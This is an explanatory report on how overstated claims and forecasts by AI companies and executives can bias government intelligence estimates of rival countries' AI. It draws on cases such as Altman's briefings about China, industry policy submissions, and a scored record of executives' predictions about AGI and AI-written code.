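# Exaggerated claims by AI companies as a source of error in national intelligence estimates

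## What is an intelligence estimate of a country's AI, and why do company claims matter to it?

An intelligence estimate is a government's written judgement, with its uncertainty stated, of something it cannot observe directly, such as a rival's missile force or the state of its AI. AI companies publicize their progress to attract investors, customers, staff and political support. A foreign government can rarely see inside those companies, so it may treat their statements as evidence of what their country can do. Sometimes a company overclaims, meaning that it states or implies more capability, or an earlier arrival, than its evidence supports. An analyst who believes such a claim will overrate the rival, but one who has learned to discount company talk also errs if they dismiss a true claim and so underrate the rival.

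### How an American estimate comes about

Most public information about intelligence estimates concerns the United States. The National Intelligence Council describes its National Intelligence Estimates as the intelligence community's "most authoritative written judgments on national security issues". The Council consists of senior analysts and outside experts and is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies.

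*National Intelligence Estimates*, a 2009 memo from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes how an estimate is produced. Senior policymakers or congressional leaders request it. An officer of the Council then circulates terms of reference, which set the questions and divide up the drafting, and analysts from several agencies write a text. After the Council has criticised the draft, agency representatives go through it line by line, attach a confidence level to each key judgement, and ask the people who collected the intelligence how good the sources were. The heads of the agencies then approve the result. The process normally takes several months and can take more than a year, during which AI can change considerably.

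An intelligence estimate draws on all the information the government has. Ford, in *Estimative Intelligence*, describes evidence running "from the most sensitively exotic to the most openly unclassified". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, a 2011 briefing for Congress, the sources include spies, intercepted communications, overhead surveillance, foreign media and websites. Analysts can therefore properly use a company's launch announcement in an estimate, alongside an intercepted call.

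According to the same briefing, these estimates cover foreign developments and do not compare American strength with foreign strength. So for an American estimate of Chinese AI, the interested sources (those that gain from being believed, whether or not their claims are true) are chiefly Chinese companies. OpenAI's and Anthropic's claims about themselves matter more to Chinese or Russian estimates, though they also matter in Washington when someone asks which country is ahead.

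Analysts writing an estimate must state how likely something is, and ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the directive that governs American intelligence analysis, assigns a range of probability to each term they may use for likelihood.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
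| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence, unlike likelihood, describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement are. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. In a hypothetical estimate, an analyst might write that a Chinese company will probably match the best American model within a year, and then, in a new sentence, that confidence is low because nearly all the evidence comes from the company. The directive also has analysts describe a source's motivation and possible bias.

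These rules came out of the failure of the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, which helped make the case for war and proved badly wrong. According to the National Intelligence University, it was among the estimates that used confidence language without explaining it. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring checks on how analysts express uncertainty. The Belfer Center memo also reports a Senate finding of "layering" in the Iraq estimate, meaning that analysts built new judgements on old ones without carrying over the old uncertainties. The same could happen with AI if one analyst accepts a company's account of its model, with a caveat, and another bases a military forecast on that analyst's paper but omits the caveat.

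The Council may not be in a good position to prevent this now. Griffin, in *Estimating the estimators*, an intelligence historian's newsletter of August 2026, describes deep staff cuts at ODNI and reports that several of the Council's senior people left in June. Curlee and Feinberg (2026), in *Gradually, and Then Suddenly*, argue that ODNI's analytic rigour and political neutrality have declined.

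### Why AI is harder to count than missiles

Rivals can collect evidence of missiles and ships because states test missiles in the open air and satellites photograph silos and shipyards. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), the yearly public report to Congress, can therefore estimate that more than 3,000 missiles threaten the American homeland today and project more than 16,000 by 2035. It also counts 42 icebreakers in Russia's Arctic fleet, eight nuclear and 34 diesel-electric, but offers no comparable figure for any country's AI.

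A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers. A satellite can photograph the data centre that holds it, and analysts can estimate the chips and electricity used, but these measure effort and don't show how capable the model is. The state usually doesn't own the file. AI "emerged organically from industry", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025), and the Pentagon has struggled with a lack of technical expertise. So the people who know best what a leading model can do work for the company that sells it.

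Some sources other than company claims are good. Many Chinese companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so a foreign government can test them itself. Procurement notices also help. Researchers at CSET, the Georgetown University centre behind *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), went through thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. Such notices don't depend on AI companies' publicity, but they show what the military wants to buy, which suppliers may not be able to deliver.

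The main gap is in models that nobody outside the company can use. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, and that the company shut off access for everyone. During the shutoff, a foreign analyst who had been paying for access to test the models had to rely on older results and on what others, including Anthropic, wrote about them.

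### Frontier models, benchmarks and AGI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, so a model can lose that status without getting any worse. The term can cover only released models or also those that companies have kept private, and the best released models trail the best private ones by an unknown amount. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser, estimated in June 2026 that the US led China by six to nine months. In the same article, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, says the Chinese may well "have things privately that are really, really good". Analysts cannot resolve the difference between these two views by looking only at released models.

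Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare models, supply most of the numbers in the public argument about who leads in AI. When the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, a leaderboard from the firm Artificial Analysis placed it alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at about a fifth of the running cost, Axios reports. Stanford's AI Index also suggests that Chinese models have largely caught up in quality. Others reply that a benchmark score does not show that China has the chips and infrastructure to compete at the frontier. Both views can be right, because a score measures one finished model and is weak evidence of how many copies a country can run or what it can build next.

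Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, but speakers define it differently. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while someone else may mean a machine with every mental ability a person has, which is a much higher bar. An analyst will therefore find it hard to use a prediction of AGI within three years in an estimate before working out which tasks the speaker has in mind. AGI also may not be a goal that both sides share. Chan (2026), in testimony to a House committee, said that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI and want AI as a general-purpose technology to speed up many sectors.

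### Signal, noise, bias and deception

The standard terms for sorting such evidence, "signal" and "noise", come from Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), a study of why the Japanese attack of December 1941 surprised the United States. A signal is a piece of evidence that points to a particular danger or intention, and noise is the competing evidence that hides it. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, including one from September 1941 in which Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report on ships in Pearl Harbor area by area. After the attack this looked like a plan for bombing, but Tokyo had also been asking about ships in other ports, and much other evidence had pointed to Southeast Asia or Siberia. Wohlstetter argued that the Americans had plenty of signals but could not pick them out at the time, and she warned that hindsight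 makes this look far easier than it was.

Company announcements about AI produce noise in this sense. There are a great many, and on the day of release, one about a real advance reads much like one about a trivial advance.

Unlike random error, bias pushes an estimate consistently in one direction. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a capability will arrive in 36 months, that companies' predictions are 12 months too early on average, and that individual predictions vary around that average with a standard deviation of 12 months. An analyst who averages 16 independent predictions divides the random error by the square root of 16, reducing it from 12 months to 3. But averaging does not reduce the bias, so the result is still near 24 months, and the analyst is more confident in a date that is about a year too early.

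Exaggerated company claims mostly bias estimates in one direction, because investors, customers and recruits all reward a company for being further ahead and reaching its goals sooner. In a military example from the Council on Foreign Relations article, some firms have marketed language models as able to replace human intelligence analysts immediately, without properly accounting for the models' tendency to produce false statements. A chief executive who sincerely expects success too soon adds as much bias as one who knowingly exaggerates.

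Deliberate deception requires someone who intends the reader to believe something false, and a state may use it to look either stronger or weaker than it is. If a company's past predictions were a year too early, an analyst can add a year to its new ones, but a deceiver who notices the correction will change the story. Foreign intelligence services read company sales pitches but are rarely the intended audience.

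Companies sometimes also have reason to say too little. Axios suggests that after the export controls of June 2026, American companies may be wary of showing their most capable models for fear of more government intervention. An analyst who always subtracts a year to correct for exaggeration will then underestimate them. But analysts can also be too ready to suspect concealment. The 2002 Iraq estimate asserted that Baghdad was hiding large parts of its weapons programmes, and once analysts believe that, finding nothing no longer counts for much against the programmes' existence. Stamos's remark about private Chinese models is a fair reminder of what outsiders cannot see, but an analyst who treated it as evidence could make the same mistake.

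### Two official judgements of 2026

Governments speak about AI in public in very different tones, and the Annual Threat Assessment of March 2026 is restrained. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) notes that the assessment treats AI far more prominently than the 2024 and 2025 editions did, but its passage on AI is cautious to the point of vagueness. The passage calls AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and describes China as the most capable competitor. It says that China aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030, but the report does not estimate whether China will succeed. The passage names no company and does not predict when any model will gain a particular capability. It also uses none of the standard probability terms, although the report uses them freely elsewhere, for example in saying that al-Qaeda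 "probably" has between 15,000 and 28,000 members.

The report may say little because the interesting material is secret. An opinion piece at OODA Loop, a security news site, defends the report on these grounds, and ODNI offers policymakers more in a classified setting. The analysts may therefore hold firmer views than the report gives.

Three months later, on 22 June 2026, the heads of the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, issued a different kind of warning in a joint statement. Five Eyes (2026) said that frontier models would probably exceed industry's current expectations and would transform both attack and defence in cyberspace, adding, "The timeline is not years, it is months." The statement gives no sources, probability term or confidence level, and it does not specify which capability would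 have to appear for the warning to come true. CyberScoop took it to mean that hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Daybreak would be broadly available within the year, but the agencies named no products.

The Five Eyes statement falls well short of the standards for an estimate. Under ODNI's directive, an estimate should give the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome, so that others can later check the judgement. But the statement is a warning, not an estimate, and it came from people who defend networks and wanted company boards to patch their systems faster. For that purpose, a false alarm does much less harm than a late one. The statement becomes a problem when a reader abroad mistakes "months" for the considered finding of five intelligence services.

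The statement does not disclose whether it drew on company claims. *Beyond the Benchmarks*, JPMorganChase's report on US–China competition, is more transparent because it states that it relies entirely on open sources. Axios reports that, according to officials, the fast rise of Chinese and Japanese models partly explains the urgency. It adds that both countries had narrowed the gap faster than intelligence agencies expected. If so, the agencies underestimated their progress. But the article's Japanese example is a product from the Tokyo company Sakana AI that switches between publicly available models, and the claim that it performs at the level of Anthropic's Mythos comes from Sakana AI itself.

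Outsiders cannot read classified estimates of AI, so they can only infer how much those estimates rely on company claims. The agencies may have intercepts, informants and test results of their own that make such claims redundant. Still, one public case suggests some reliance. When Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, presented the threat assessment to the Senate, she said that AI "will likely accelerate" cyber threats (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026). Her only example was an August 2025 extortion campaign against government, health care, emergency services and religious institutions. She did not give a source, but the example closely matches a case that Anthropic had made public that same month in a report on criminals' misuse of its model.

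## By what routes do company claims reach governments?

Anthropic published its report on criminal misuse publicly, so whoever prepared Gabbard's testimony could have drawn on it without speaking to the company. Companies also brief officials in private, respond to formal requests for comment, testify to legislatures and launch projects alongside political leaders. Officials then encounter the same claims again in the press and in reports by commissions and think tanks. The route matters because an official in a meeting can ask the speaker for evidence, while someone who reads the claim third-hand may not know that a company made it.

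### What Altman told intelligence officials about China

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the best-documented private briefing in their April 2026 *New Yorker* profile of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. At a meeting in the summer of 2017, Altman told US intelligence officials that an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" was under way in China. To keep up, he said, OpenAI would need billions from the government. When the officials pressed him for evidence, he replied, "I've heard things." He repeated the claim at several later meetings. After one of them he told an official that he would follow up with evidence, but Farrow and Marantz write that he never did.

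An official who looked into the supposed project found no evidence for it and told the magazine, "It was just being used as a sales pitch." Altman told the magazine that he did not recall describing Beijing's efforts in exactly this way, which falls short of a denial. He published a longer statement a few days later, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. He called the profile "incendiary" and admitted that he was conflict-averse and had made many mistakes, but the passages in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* contain nothing about China.

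In this case Altman overstated a rival's progress rather than his own company's, so the claim bore directly on Washington's estimate of China and would have pushed it upward. He also had no obvious advantage over his listeners in judging the claim, since their job is to find out about secret Chinese programmes.

He may have heard a garbled account of a real Chinese plan. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that China's State Council published a plan in 2017 to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and that American technology and defence circles noticed at once. But this was an industrial plan, and Transformer reports no concerted move by Beijing since then to centralize computing power, which a large state-led AGI effort would need.

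Altman's habits make the official's reading more plausible. He emailed Elon Musk in May 2015 to propose a Manhattan Project for AI, and Marantz says in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that the enemy in this analogy was China when the subject was national security and Google when it was corporate competition.

In 2017, OpenAI's leaders also discussed a "countries plan" to play governments off against each other, perhaps through a bidding war for the company's technology. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described it as a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation would need to fund OpenAI and refusing would be "kind of dangerous". The company dropped the idea after staff talked of quitting, and Greg Brockman, the co-founder behind it, says he was not serious. The plan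 suggests that people at OpenAI had thought about using rivalry between states to raise money, though it doesn't prove that Altman invented the Chinese project.

Companies still talk privately with officials, now often about particular models. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026), Altman spoke of a "collaborative back and forth" with the commerce and treasury secretaries in the weeks before the wide release of GPT-5.6. He did not say what the company had changed. A foreign intelligence service could learn from this that senior officials took the model seriously, but not whether they were responding to test results or to OpenAI's description of the model.

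### The call to Trump and the Stargate launch

Altman spoke to Donald Trump by phone on 17 January 2025, three days before the inauguration. NBC Philadelphia (2025) carried a CNBC report that they talked at length about AI's potential and the need to develop it in the United States. Kang and Metz's New York Times article *How Altman sidestepped Musk to win over President Trump* puts the call at 25 minutes. Citing three people familiar with the call, it reports that Altman told Trump that the industry would achieve AGI during his administration, and that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had completed a $100 billion deal to build data centres to get there before Chinese competitors.

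On 21 January Altman stood behind Trump at the White House while the president presented the deal under the name Stargate and said that no AI building project had ever come close to it in size. The deal had been in preparation for months, and Kang and Metz write that the partners timed the announcement so that Trump could take credit for it.

A foreign analyst watching the event could safely conclude that the new president supported a very large data-centre building programme, but would have been wrong to conclude that the American government had assessed the technology and found AGI to be close. According to Kang and Metz, Trump got the forecast from Altman, who wanted the announcement.

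The forecast was also public. Keegan (2025) reported in *Altman* on 6 January that Altman had told Bloomberg the same thing, while admitting that he had changed the criteria for AGI. Kang and Metz's account of the call includes no such qualification. On inauguration day, Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* that Altman was playing down talk that OpenAI was close to superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. Altman could consistently believe that AGI was up to four years away and that his company did not have it yet. But a foreign analyst who read only the rumours that week would have formed a very different picture of OpenAI from one who read only the denial.

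### Submissions and testimony

In February 2025 the US government asked the public for ideas for an AI Action Plan. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) limited each response to 15 pages and required respondents to state that the government could reuse the contents "without attribution".

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, replied on 13 March. Lehane (2025) wrote that America's AI sector was approaching AGI, that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". He listed four strategic advantages for China: the state's power to marshal resources, its Belt and Road programme of foreign infrastructure, regulation of AI by American states, and copyright rules that restrict what Western companies can use for training. OpenAI was asking Washington to remove the last two by overriding the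 state laws and protecting AI companies' use of copyrighted material. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the letter, with at least one in every policy proposal.

This makes the letter lobbying, though parts of it may still be accurate. Lehane was fairly restrained about DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese model that had caused alarm that January. He judged it "at best on par with several US models", when he could have made a stronger claim to frighten officials.

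Anthropic had replied a week earlier. Anthropic (2025) avoided the term AGI and defined "powerful AI" as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines and can work on their own for hours, days or even weeks. It told the government that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In a summary on its website, Anthropic wrote, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027." Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* then reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, expected such systems to reach consumers as early as the next year. An early possibility in the filing had become an expectation in the summary, and the article added consumers. An analyst who saw only the summary would have taken Anthropic to be more certain than it was in its submission to the government. (Whether the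 forecast came true is a separate matter.)

Company leaders have also testified in person. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which sells data and AI services to the Pentagon, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Transformer, which reports both cases, compares this claim with private investment, where the United States leads. Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI, while the Chinese company Zhipu raised about $2 billion in its funding rounds and public offering. Wang may have been counting something else, such as government budgets. An analyst who later finds "three times" in a briefing paper cannot ask him what he counted, as members of Congress could at the hearing.

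### The commission that proposed a Manhattan Project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress on relations with China. Its first recommendation in November 2024 was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Under the plan in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the commission's annual report, Congress would authorise the executive branch to sign broad, multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating so that the project received national priority.

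The chapter is based on a hearing in February 2024, consultations with experts and open-source research. Its key findings are that the United States "currently leads the world in developing robust AI models", that America and its partners have the advantage in advanced chips, and that China is having "mixed success" in AI. They do not include any claim that China has a programme to build AGI. AGI appears only a handful of times in the full report, always in connection with the recommendation. The report's definition of AGI is also inconsistent, since it covers systems "as good as" people and then requires them to surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task".

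Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, nevertheless told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Helberg also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to militaries. His second argument was that countries that are first to exploit a period of rapid technological change can shift the balance of power. This could be true even if China had no AGI programme. It is a respectable reason to want a large American effort, but it is not evidence of what China was doing.

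Most later evidence weighs against Helberg's claim about a race. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the idea of a race between the two countries "powerful, yet misleading". Transformer finds no reference to AGI in the AI+ Initiative, China's main AI strategy, though the five-year plan of March 2026 includes a line about exploring paths to it. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they are pursuing AGI, so Helberg's claim would have been better supported if it had been about Chinese companies.

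The commission did not cite a company for its proposal, but the idea had circulated in the industry for years. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how such a programme might work, presents the commission's recommendation as a sign of "growing calls" for government involvement. It traces the idea to Silicon Valley and to a June 2024 manifesto by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Transformer reports that Aschenbrenner later started a hedge fund that invests in chips and energy and now manages more than $1.5 billion.

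An earlier body, the National Security Commission on AI, had closer ties to companies. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive. In 2021 it called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. Transformer describes the commission as "stacked with industry insiders" and reports that some of its people and ideas moved into the Biden administration, which imposed sweeping chip controls in October 2022. Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for work at RAND and CSET, two of the think tanks it discusses.

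### How one claim comes to look like several

Circular reporting occurs when an analyst receives the same claim from several outlets and mistakes the repetition for independent confirmation. Altman's forecast of AGI could have reached a foreign analyst in early 2025 in at least four forms.

| Date in 2025 | Where the claim appeared | Who stood behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 January | Keegan, reporting a Bloomberg interview | Altman |
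| 17 January | The call to Trump | Altman |
| February | Kang and Metz, citing three people familiar with the call | Altman |
| 13 March | Lehane, writing that the American industry "approaches" AGI | Altman's company |

The three people who spoke to the New York Times are good evidence that Altman made the forecast, but not that it was right. Secret collection can make the problem worse. If a foreign service had intercepted a White House aide saying that AGI would arrive before January 2029, the report would have looked like inside knowledge and seemed to confirm the newspapers. But if the aide had heard it from Trump, and Trump from Altman, the service would only have collected a statement that Altman had already given to Bloomberg.

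In the previous section's example, averaging 16 predictions cut the random error from 12 months to 3 only because the predictions were independent. If all 16 repeat one executive's prediction, the error stays at 12 months, and an analyst who believes it is 3 is far too confident.

Many predictions are only partly independent. Anthropic also wrote in its filing that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", and it had its own models and measurements to draw on. But former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and both Anthropic and OpenAI gain if officials believe that the technology is close. The error of an average is the individual error multiplied by the square root of (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of predictions and *r* is the correlation between their errors. If the individual error is 12 months and the correlation is 0.5, averaging 16 predictions still leaves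 an error of almost 9 months, and adding more predictions cannot reduce it below about 8.5.

Under the rule on reuse without attribution, a government can lose track of where its own material came from. After the AI Action Plan appeared in July 2025, Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's submission. In an October letter to the White House science office, OpenAI (2025) said it was pleased to see the plan recognize how critical AI is to the national interest. An official reading that letter might have taken it as outside support for the plan, although OpenAI had urged much the same view on the office in March.

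The loop was only partial, since the government had many other respondents and officials could have reached the same view on their own. Not everyone in the White House accepted the companies' forecasts along with their proposals. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction".

Company submissions to one government also reach its rival through news reports. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, covered OpenAI's letter three days after it was dated and wrote that Lehane "acknowledged" that the American advantage was shrinking. People tend to believe an admission because it goes against the speaker's interests. Lehane's statement supported OpenAI's requests, so a Chinese reader who relied on CGTN would have given it too much weight.

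The story of the 2017 briefings needs the same care. Kanchwala (2026) writes in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* that intelligence officials, in the plural, found no evidence of the Chinese project. Landymore writes that one official concluded Altman "had made it all up", which goes further than the official's quoted remark about a sales pitch. Thezvi and Transformer also tell the story, but all four accounts depend on Farrow and Marantz's article, so they don't make it more reliable.

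### The companies' case for warning officials

Companies have a good reply, which is that they see the technology first. In its March 2025 filing, Anthropic told the government that it had found "concerning improvements" in the ability of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its newest model, to help with parts of biological weapons development. It added that its own tests and voluntary exercises with the American and British government testing institutes supported this finding. The institutes could hardly have run those exercises before release without Anthropic's cooperation. If a company kept quiet for fear that officials would call its warning hype, the government would find out later, perhaps from an attack. Altman made a similar case to Congress in 2023, saying that the technology could "go quite wrong" and that OpenAI wanted to be vocal about it.

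Anthropic also asked the government to hire specialists, build secure computing facilities and develop the capacity to test any powerful model, foreign or domestic. A company would have little reason to ask for this if it expected officials to catch it exaggerating. OpenAI proposed government testing too, but testing would be voluntary, and companies that took part would get relief from state laws.

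The argument is strongest for what a company has measured in its own models. It is weaker for forecasts, although these may draw on results that outsiders have not seen, and weaker still for a rival's secret plans. Anthropic nevertheless asked for "systematic collaboration" between AI companies and intelligence agencies, including those of the Five Eyes, to monitor what adversaries can do. Companies can offer help such as technical skill and records of foreign attempts to misuse their models. But Anthropic also asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China in the same filing, and evidence of fast Chinese progress would help it get them. This arrangement would make American companies regular sources for American estimates of China, even though they have an interest in what those estimates conclude.

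Officials can limit that risk by asking for evidence they can check. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek's R1 had answered most of its questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious. Anyone can download R1, so a government laboratory could ask it similar questions and see whether Anthropic was right. In 2017 Altman gave the officials no such evidence, and one of them had to look for a Chinese project with no source to start from.

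## How accurate have AI executives' predictions been?

A government laboratory can test an existing model, but nobody can test a forecast until its date arrives. When an executive predicts AGI, officials can still check how earlier predictions turned out. The table lists twelve prominent predictions, with their results as of early December 2026.

| Speaker and date | Prediction | Deadline | Result |
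|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Altman, January 2025 | AGI during Trump's administration | January 2029 | Too vague to score |
| Amodei, March 2025 | In three to six months, "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | In twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all" of it | March 2026 | Too vague to score |
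| Amodei, March 2025 | In two to four years, models "as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners" in many fields | March 2029 | Open |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Open |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated research intern | September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Open |
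| Musk, January 2026 | AI "smarter than any human", perhaps in 2026 and "no later than next year" | End of 2027 | Open |
| Clark, May 2026 | A chance of over 60% that an AI model fully trains its successor | End of 2028 | Open |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI within two to three years | October 2029 | Open |
| Legg, November 2026 | A chance of over 50% of "Minimal AGI" | End of 2027 | Open |

Only three of the twelve predictions have a clear result. One of those came true, and OpenAI itself made that judgment. Three results are too few to calculate an accuracy rate, and a list of famous predictions also leaves out the cautious ones that nobody repeated.

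Elon Musk made his 2024 prediction while his start-up xAI was preparing a new version of its Grok chatbot. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) quotes the wording in the table. A Reuters report of the same interview, published in the Otago Daily Times as *Musk predicts AI smarter than the smartest human by next year*, also has him saying "within two years", which would extend the deadline to April 2026. The best evidence that he missed the earlier date is that he was still predicting such an AI for the end of that year or the next when he spoke at Davos in January 2026, as NDTV reported. His predicted date had slipped by 12 months in 21 months, but the remaining wait had shrunk from about 20 months to about 11, so he was not simply repeating that it was two years away.

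In September 2026, OpenAI announced in a post titled *Research acceleration* that it had built its research intern. Whether that is true depends on what an intern must be able to do. In a follow-up post in November, the company estimated how its agents had done on October's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They had completed 46% of these unaided, with success rates ranging from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models. Many human interns would do no better, so OpenAI's claim is defensible. But the prediction was also a goal, and OpenAI could decide how much money and computing power to devote to meeting it.

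### Ninety per cent of which code?

At an event in March 2025, Dario Amodei forecast that AI would write 90% of code (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He was less confident that it would write "essentially all" code, and qualified that claim with "may". He was answering a question about jobs and did not limit the forecast to his own company. The forecast should have been easy to score, because people can count code. But Fortune (2025) dropped the "may" in a photo caption, so a reader who scored the caption would have judged a stronger claim than the one he made.

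When the six months were up, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, how accurate the forecast had been, and Claude's answer began with the grade F. Amodei disagreed, telling Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, in an interview that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true "on many teams" but not uniformly.

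Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examines the exchange, drawing partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, gave Amodei the benefit of the doubt by counting only Anthropic's code. It still estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines merged into the company's shared codebase, and that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. Including scripts that are run once and discarded might have brought the total close to 90%, but few listeners would have had those in mind.

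Redwood also quantified the error. It interpreted Amodei's forecast as a 65% chance of success within six months, which left 35% for what actually happened, and it expected the real wait to be 9 to 15 months. Redwood's author had expected the forecast to fail, and estimated that this prediction beat Amodei's by a little over one "bit". That is a clear but modest advantage, since one bit is the difference between giving the actual outcome a 70% chance and giving it 35%.

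Anthropic's later figures roughly match Redwood's estimate. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's coding tool, put AI's share of code across the company at "pretty much 100%", while the company's figure was 70–90%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the share of merged code at more than 80% in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. So fourteen months after the forecast, Anthropic was near 90% and may not have passed it.

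The industry as a whole is much further away. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code. *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026) contrasts this with a survey by Sonar, which makes code-checking software, and notes that nobody has measured the industry's overall share. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports another survey, from the toolmaker JetBrains. Others have counted contributions on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) gives the site's count of pull requests, or proposed changes, and *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (AI World, 2026) covers a million important open-source projects.

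| Measure | AI's share | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged at Anthropic | Over 80% | May 2026 | Anthropic |
| New code at Google | 75% | April 2026 | EconoTimes |
| New code, in JetBrains' survey of developers | 47% | 2026 | Cross |
| Code that AI generated or significantly assisted, in Sonar's survey | 42% | 2025 | EconoTimes |
| GitHub pull requests with a first draft by a detectable AI agent | Over 40% | September 2026 | Rojas |
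| Python functions by US programmers on GitHub, in a study in *Science* | About 29% | Reported January 2026 | Fortune |
| Pull requests with an AI agent as co-author in a million open-source projects | 10% | May 2026 | AI World |

All these figures could be correct, since they count different things. A company's figure is weak evidence about the industry, because a few AI companies write only a small part of the world's code. If, hypothetically, firms like Anthropic wrote 5% of all code and used AI for 80% of theirs, while everyone else used AI for 40%, AI would write 42% of the industry's code.

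Amodei's forecast came true months late if it was about Anthropic, but if it was about the whole industry, it had still not come true fifteen months after its deadline. In *Dario Amodei*, a forum thread about the forecast, one commenter takes it to mean economically useful code, which nobody measures. *Claim Chowder* (2026), a post on the technology blog Daring Fireball, revisits the forecast after a year. The blogger had saved it expecting to laugh at it, but he concluded that Amodei "was only wrong insofar as his remarks were too facile".

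A foreign analyst needs the company figure to judge how far a leading laboratory has automated its own work, and the industry figure to judge the effect on the rival's economy. Neither figure measures how much faster the work gets done. Redwood guessed that engineers with 90% of their code written by AI would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

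### How a loose definition protects a forecast

Predictions of AGI are harder to score because the speaker can define the term after the deadline. Altman had already changed his criteria when he told Trump that the industry would reach AGI during his administration. In September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released its Astra model, he told customers that he expected it to be the first that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", and called this "a very AGI-like thing", Axios reports. If such invention counts as AGI, Altman's forecast may have come true more than two years early, but it has not yet come true by the definition in OpenAI's charter, which covers most economically valuable work.

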